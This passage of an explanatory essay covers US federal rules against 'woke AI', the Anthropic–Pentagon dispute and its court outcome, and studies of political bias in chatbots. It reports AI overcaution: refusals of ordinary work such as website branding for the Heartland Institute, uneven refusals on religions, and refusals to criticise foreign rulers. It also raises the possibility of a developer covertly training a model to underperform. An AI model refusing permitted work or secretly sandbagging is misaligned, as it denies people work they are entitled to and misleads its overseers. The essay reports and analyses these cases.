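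Contractors objected strongly, and GSA published a new draft on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared the two drafts for clients of the law firm Jenner & Block in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA had dropped both the ban on refusals and the "any lawful" licence. The government would get the product's commercially available features, for the purposes set out in the contract. But GSA had tightened the duty of neutrality, and contractors now had to "ensure" compliance rather than make commercial efforts towards it. The June draft no longer mentioned DEI. It listed the ways ideology might get into a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. It also required GSA to disclose its benchmarks if it punished a contractor for bias.

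The lawyers advised contractors to talk to their AI suppliers about "content-moderation policies and safety guardrails", ordinary product features that had become a legal risk. The risk was real because many contractors resell models that other companies trained, and even those companies can't guarantee that a model will never give a slanted answer. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms with major objections to the draft clause, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

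GSA also gave up its ban on encoding partisan or ideological judgments. The final clause, which Will (2026) described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, requires "reasonable efforts" to make an LLM prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. This is mostly a softer form of the truth-seeking principle. The government can still run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content", and it can now suspend a model at any time. Vendors must still report changes that weaken "safety guardrails".

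GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before it formally rewrites them. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. GSA planned to add it to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts, on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking was still to come in late November, as Zava (2026) noted in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

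Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the removal of most references to the Unbiased AI Principles. She told FedScoop that the changes reflected how "unworkable" the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less relieved. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), she supported testing models for bias but said she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared it could be code for content that officials had decided to punish. The phrase is vague enough to justify her worry. If a model mentions racial discrimination when answering a question about the history of American housing, one official could mark that as ideology and another as necessary context.

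### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While GSA was preparing its first draft, the Pentagon was already trying to remove guardrails from Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to lift every usage restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

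According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control and that existing law had not anticipated what AI would do for surveillance. Anthropic's limits on both uses were in an acceptable use policy. The company had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used its model.

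On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

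Trump was using "woke" in a new way. In his 2025 order, the word had referred to answers about race and sex, and M-26-04 had not applied to national security systems. Now he was objecting to a private company setting limits on the military, and he added "woke" as a familiar insult. Anthropic's two limits did not concern what Claude said about politics.

The two sides also used different words for the limits. In an essay that January, Amodei had called for "guardrails" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The judge, Rita Lin, later used the same word for his contract proposals. Trump complained of "Terms of Service", and Hegseth complained of "veto power" and "ideological whims".

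By law, a supply-chain risk is the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the only analysis behind the designation. He argued that Claude was a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and that Anthropic could disable or alter it during an operation. The government later dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly change a future model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". In effect, the government feared that if Anthropic lost the argument over the contract, it might train the same limits into the model as undisclosed guardrails.

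The fear has some basis, because a developer could train a model to do poor work on surveillance without telling the buyer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, though Anthropic worked to fix this and nothing suggested malice. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's black-box model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before deploying it, and a deployed model does not change. Michael's conduct is also hard to reconcile with his analysis, since on March 4, the day after the formal designation, he wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

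Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by giving the company no notice or chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the supply-chain law and acted arbitrarily. She rejected a claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers, and wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI vendor.

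The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit. At both sides' request, that court paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled in a related case. The appeal was still paused when Lin ruled in August. She refused the government's request to delay her permanent injunction by a week.

### Does removing a guardrail compel speech?

Lin's ruling protected Amodei's statements about Claude but did not settle how far the government may dictate what Claude says. In a footnote, she declined to rule on whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint.

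The First Amendment also bars the government from forcing people to speak. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated a social media company's choice of posts for its main feed as the company's own expression. If a company's choice of what its chatbot will write is similar, an order to remove a guardrail forces the company to produce text it has decided not to produce. An order to be neutral has the same problem, because an official has to decide which judgments count as ideological. On this view, the campaign against censorship by companies leads to government control of what chatbots write, which is much closer to censorship in the strict sense.

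The argument works better for a written guideline on how to discuss abortion, which looks like an editorial decision, than for a refusal that nobody at the company intended. It also fits Anthropic's two limits poorly, because they mostly concern what the military does with Claude, and aiming a weapon is not speech.

Defenders of the government can reply that a buyer may choose what it buys. An agency that commissions a training manual can specify the contents, and a writer who dislikes them can turn down the job. Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Amodei accepted much of this argument and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it wanted terms Anthropic would not accept.

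That reply justifies walking away from a deal, but Hegseth also tried to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to defence. Lin held that this was an exercise of sovereign power, outside the government's role as a customer. His threat to use the Defense Production Act also went beyond that role, because a customer who dislikes a seller's terms can't normally force the sale. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2013, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, when it held that the government may set conditions on a programme it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it.

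The 2025 order looks fairly safe by that standard because it covers only what agencies buy and lets vendors disclose a judgment instead of removing it. GSA's abandoned ban on refusals might have been safe too, as long as it applied only to the government's own use.

Federal contract terms can still affect the chatbots that the public uses. Training a separate model for the government costs money, so a company that has to pass a federal test for ideological content may change the model that everyone uses. This isn't inevitable, since Anthropic supplied national security agencies with dedicated Claude Gov models under a looser usage policy than its commercial one. But changing a political slant learned in post-training for the government alone is much harder than loosening a usage policy, which only requires editing a document. A company that depends on federal contracts also has little reason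 to keep selling the public a version that officials have called woke.

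## Do guardrails make chatbots politically biased?

Federal pressure could correct a slant in chatbots or add one, depending on how they answer now. Critics claim that chatbots lean left, that guardrails cause the lean, and that refusals fall more heavily on conservatives. Each claim needs its own evidence. A model could pick up left-leaning opinions from its training text and never refuse a request. Another could have no lean but refuse conservatives more often because a clumsy content filter reacts to words they tend to use. The evidence of a left lean is strong, but the evidence that guardrails cause it is much weaker, and the evidence on refusals varies from model to model.

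### Ways to measure a slant

Researchers first tested chatbots for political bias with quizzes written for people. In 2023 David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 of them, and its results were left-leaning on 14, according to Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's *POW* (2025). In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six leaned left on all three. On 500 survey questions that sharply divide American voters, 70–77% of the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans.

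Then they added a sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and the share fell to 14–43%. A user who claimed to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models infer who is asking, and that a bare list of political questions looks like the work of an academic who wants liberal answers. When they asked the models which answer the unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. This is some evidence for their explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that what a model reports about its user may have little to do with how it produces its answers. The results would also look much the same if the models leaned left by default and went along with anyone who stated their politics. Either way, a questionnaire measures the answers given to an unidentified user, and a Republican who mentions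 their politics may get very different ones.

Researchers can also show people real chatbot answers and ask which way the answers lean. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. This method tests the kind of text chatbot users read, but readers can mistake an unwelcome fact for a slant, and they can't easily notice what an answer leaves out.

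A paired-prompt test, which Vought gave as an example in his memo to agencies, compares a chatbot's answers to matching political requests and can catch uneven treatment that no single user would see. But the results depend on someone's judgment of which requests match and on a grader, usually another LLM, to evaluate the answers. A model that refuses every political request can also pass as perfectly even-handed.

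Suppose a researcher writes 100 pairs of conservative and liberal requests, and a model refuses 12 of the conservative ones and 4 of the liberal ones, a gap of 8 percentage points. In three pairs it refuses both requests, which leaves nine pairs where it refuses only the conservative one and one where it refuses only the liberal one. If the model were equally likely to refuse either side, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time (2 × 11/1,024), so the gap probably isn't luck.

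The gap could still have several causes. Perhaps six of those nine conservative requests were for an article claiming that fraud decided the 2020 election, while the liberal requests paired with them were for criticism of the Electoral College. In that case the researcher matched the pairs badly, and a rule against false claims about elections explains most of the gap. If the pairs were fair, the cause could be a content filter, the system prompt, post-training or the original training text. To find out which, someone would have to change one at a time and repeat the test. For a commercial chatbot, usually only the company can do that.

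### The companies' own tests

Two of the best-known bias tests come from companies that make the chatbots. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, checking for five faults, including one-sided coverage, opinions stated as the model's own and "political refusals". The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored no worse than 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Refusals were rare, and angry liberal questions made the answers more biased than angry conservative ones did, which fits a left lean if the model was going along with the user.

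OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias, which could still mean up to 100,000 biased answers in every billion. The estimate counts every answer, but few questions have a political slant, so the share of political answers that are biased would be more useful.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic released its own test a month later, as the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The test uses 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics to measure even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing views, and refusals, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* (Stephen's Lighthouse). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, so Anthropic is unlikely to have rigged the test in its own favour.

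Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading, though, so Anthropic was using Claude to measure a quality it had trained Claude to have. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one was pleasant and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic conceded in its announcement that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported.

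### Where Grok comes out

In early 2026 Musk promoted a new version of Grok with screenshots of short answers. Asked whether America is on stolen land, ChatGPT and Claude eventually answered yes, Gemini called the question complex and Grok replied "No". An xAI spokesperson said the "woke mind virus" had "lobotomized" rival chatbots, according to Miller (2026) in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. But a flat no to a contested question is as political as a flat yes, and the screenshots suggest that Grok took a side its owner liked rather than staying neutral.

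More systematic tests disagree about Grok. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* compared Grok 4 with three rivals in 2025 and found all four left of centre, with Grok and Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that put Grok with the left-leaning majority and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight. Some of the disagreement probably comes from xAI's frequent changes to Grok's instructions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as Washington's politics shifted. It used "guardrails" to mean limits intended to keep chatbots out of politics, almost the opposite of what critics mean, and found most of these limits easy to get around.

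The most detailed independent comparison is in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. The researchers had models argue for and against 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. GPT-5.5 graded how closely the paired answers matched in tone and framing, and separately how helpful each answer was. The researchers also reran Anthropic's test on several newer models.

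| Model | Matching tone | Helpfulness | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 88% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 73% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 79% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 72% | 53% |

One version of Grok did better than any other commercial model in the study, and another had the lowest average, so claims about Grok's neutrality mean little without a version number. The scores show only that a model treated the two sides differently, not which side it favoured, so Grok 4.3's 53% could come from a tilt either way.

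The paper includes an example that would have supported the critics of 2023. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for attacks on Christianity and on Islam, it wrote a long list of the harms Christianity had done, but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered criticism of particular laws and movements instead. The researchers chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such refusals are, but it does show that uneven refusals still occur, regardless of OpenAI's averages.

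### Training text or post-training?

In 2023, when Grok turned out more progressive than its admirers wanted, Musk blamed the internet. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used LLMs to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the data for pre-training, the first stage of training, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The LLMs missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

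They then compared the positions in the text with the models' own positions on eight issues, including migration and welfare. For OLMo 3, the one model whose post-training data they could also examine, the correlation was already above 0.9 before post-training. The lean seems to come mostly from the text, as Musk said. But a correlation based on eight issues is rough, and nobody retrained a model on different text to see whether its answers would change.

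Post-training probably strengthens the lean. OLMo 3's two post-training datasets contained less political material, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to one in the first and 4.5 to one in the second. Phan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which 18 models favoured Biden over Trump, more strongly after post-training. This gives the critics some support, but much of post-training teaches a model to answer questions at all. A progressive sample answer about housing isn't a guardrail, because it shows the model what to say rather than limiting what it can say.

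Azzopardi and Moshfeghi came closer to separating a model's political lean from the limits on what it will say. They had 27 models write essays on 62 political statements, first with no assigned role and then in the role of people at the extremes of left and right, authoritarian and libertarian. On an economic scale from −10 (far left) to 10, GPT-4's default position was −0.6 and the newer GPT-5-mini's was −6.2. Yet GPT-5-mini would argue for views covering 62% of the possible space, up from 45% for GPT-4. Models from several other companies changed in the same way. If refusals caused the lean, looser limits should have reduced it, but the lean grew as the limits loosened. The remaining limits were uneven, and most models would not or could not write essays for authoritarian or free-market libertarian positions.

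Some guardrails are meant to reduce slant. Anthropic uses system prompts and training that rewards neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, paired answers became more alike in tone, but they also became less helpful by about the same amount. The researchers got better results by training a small open model, Qwen3-14B, with about 1,000 prompts. Its scores rose from 21% to 62% on matching tone and from 52% to 95% on helpfulness. On Anthropic's test, which they had not trained it for, its score rose from 82% to 98%.

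### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Thilo Hagendorff (2025), a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, argues that models trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias" and that nobody should try to remove it. He is writing about "alignment", the training of models to follow such aims, rather than guardrails. He reasons that the left puts avoiding harm and treating people fairly first, while companies do not train models to respect loyalty, authority or tradition. He adds that honesty means following the best evidence, which the far right more often rejects on climate change and vaccines. He says the lean appears to enter in post-training, where companies teach these values. He concludes that researchers who call it a bias are arguing against harmlessness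 and honesty.

The claim about post-training looks wrong, or at least overstated, because Ceron and colleagues found the same political lean in models that had not been post-trained.

The claim about honesty is right on some subjects. A truthful chatbot will contradict people who deny that humans are warming the climate, who are mostly on the right. An engineer quoted in Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* found misleading climate claims in about 10% of Grok's answers in 2025, and said no other major model made them. But honesty can favour the right too. Most academic economists reject the supposed benefits of rent control, a policy more popular on the left, though they also reject the Republican belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Evidence can't settle some other political questions, such as how much a country should tax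 the rich.

Harm is the weakest part of the argument, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Someone who believes a fetus is a person sees abortion as a very serious harm, and training a model to avoid harm "neutrally" would require deciding whether they are right. Hagendorff could reply that companies train models on a liberal idea of harm, which is probably true, but that makes the lean a choice, as the critics have said. His argument also does little to justify uneven refusals. A company may decide that attacks on a religious minority do more damage than attacks on a majority, but that judgment doesn't follow from honesty, so the company would have to argue for it.

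### The Heartland complaint

Conservatives still complain about refusals. In June 2026 Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank known for disputing mainstream climate science, wrote that Claude had refused to help a colleague brand a website for the group. In *Claude shows the future*, Kendal (2026) called the refusal "AI-era censorship" and warned that companies could deny AI tools to "lawful groups with disfavored views".

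If the exchange happened as Kendal described it, this refusal is worse than the one over the Trump poem. Website branding is ordinary commercial work, and Claude seems to have refused more because of the client than because of the task. The refusal he quoted included an offer to reconsider, so it was not a ban on the group. But his account comes from one colleague's conversation, and chatbots often answer the same request differently on another try. One test would be to send the request fifty times for Heartland and fifty times for Greenpeace, then compare the refusal rates.

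That same month The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, criticised Anthropic in *AI Claims Political Neutrality* over the left-leaning donors behind some of its partners on election safeguards. A spokesperson replied that internal and independent tests "consistently show that Claude provides balanced responses". "Consistently" is too strong, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the six models that leaned left on all of Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaires.

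### Refusals to criticise rulers

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, published the clearest recent evidence of political refusals, a study of ten models that has little to do with American parties. Working in English from Australia, its researchers made seven kinds of political request, including requests for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. They asked about five countries that restrict speech (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five freer ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

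Fortune (2026) reported that the models refused, on average, 34% of requests to criticise authorities in the restrictive countries and 14% in the freer ones. Claude wrote pamphlets against Trump and King Charles but declined to write them against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). The models varied widely, and the summary of the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) lists Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI as makers of models that were significantly less likely to criticise restrictive regimes. The summary does not list Musk's company, xAI, whose models the Board also tested, so xAI has a fair claim to fewer political guardrails on this measure.

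A cautious model might discourage protest in Saudi Arabia because protesters there risk prison. That reason doesn't apply to a pamphlet for a demonstration in Brisbane. The Board wrote of "free speech infringements by proxy", since the refusals extend the effect of foreign laws to people those laws don't govern. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News used "guardrails" only for government rules on AI.

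This is closer to censorship in the strict sense than anything in the Trump poem affair, because the refusals resemble governments' speech laws. But the Board could not determine the cause. It suggested that the models may have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies had weighed their legal risks. If a company trained its model to obey Thai law everywhere, it made a bad choice and could reverse it. If the bias came from the data, state censorship could affect a chatbot even without a guardrail, because people in a censored country publish less criticism for a model to learn from. A separate study published in Nature in May 2026 points to the training data. ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

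That July the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sought comments on a proposal addressing its concern that companies secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Clay Calvert (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, called the agency's premise "speculative" and the problem the Board had found "real". He is right that the Board had measurements, but they compared countries and can't show whether the models treat Republicans and Democrats alike.

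### What a warning of bias does

Even false accusations of bias can change how people respond to a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for instance that a government's budget works like a household's. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation.

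Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of Altman, beside Trump for Democrats and beside Nancy Pelosi for Republicans. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less (the plausible range is 16% to 40%). The share of people who gave up the belief entirely was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. Those who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped listening.

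The effect was similar in both parties. This matters for the "woke AI" campaign because a politician who tells supporters that a chatbot is biased against them can make them harder to correct, whether or not the charge is true. The experiment measured beliefs right after one short conversation, so it can't show the effect of hearing such messages for years. Among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but the chatbot still changed many Republicans' minds.
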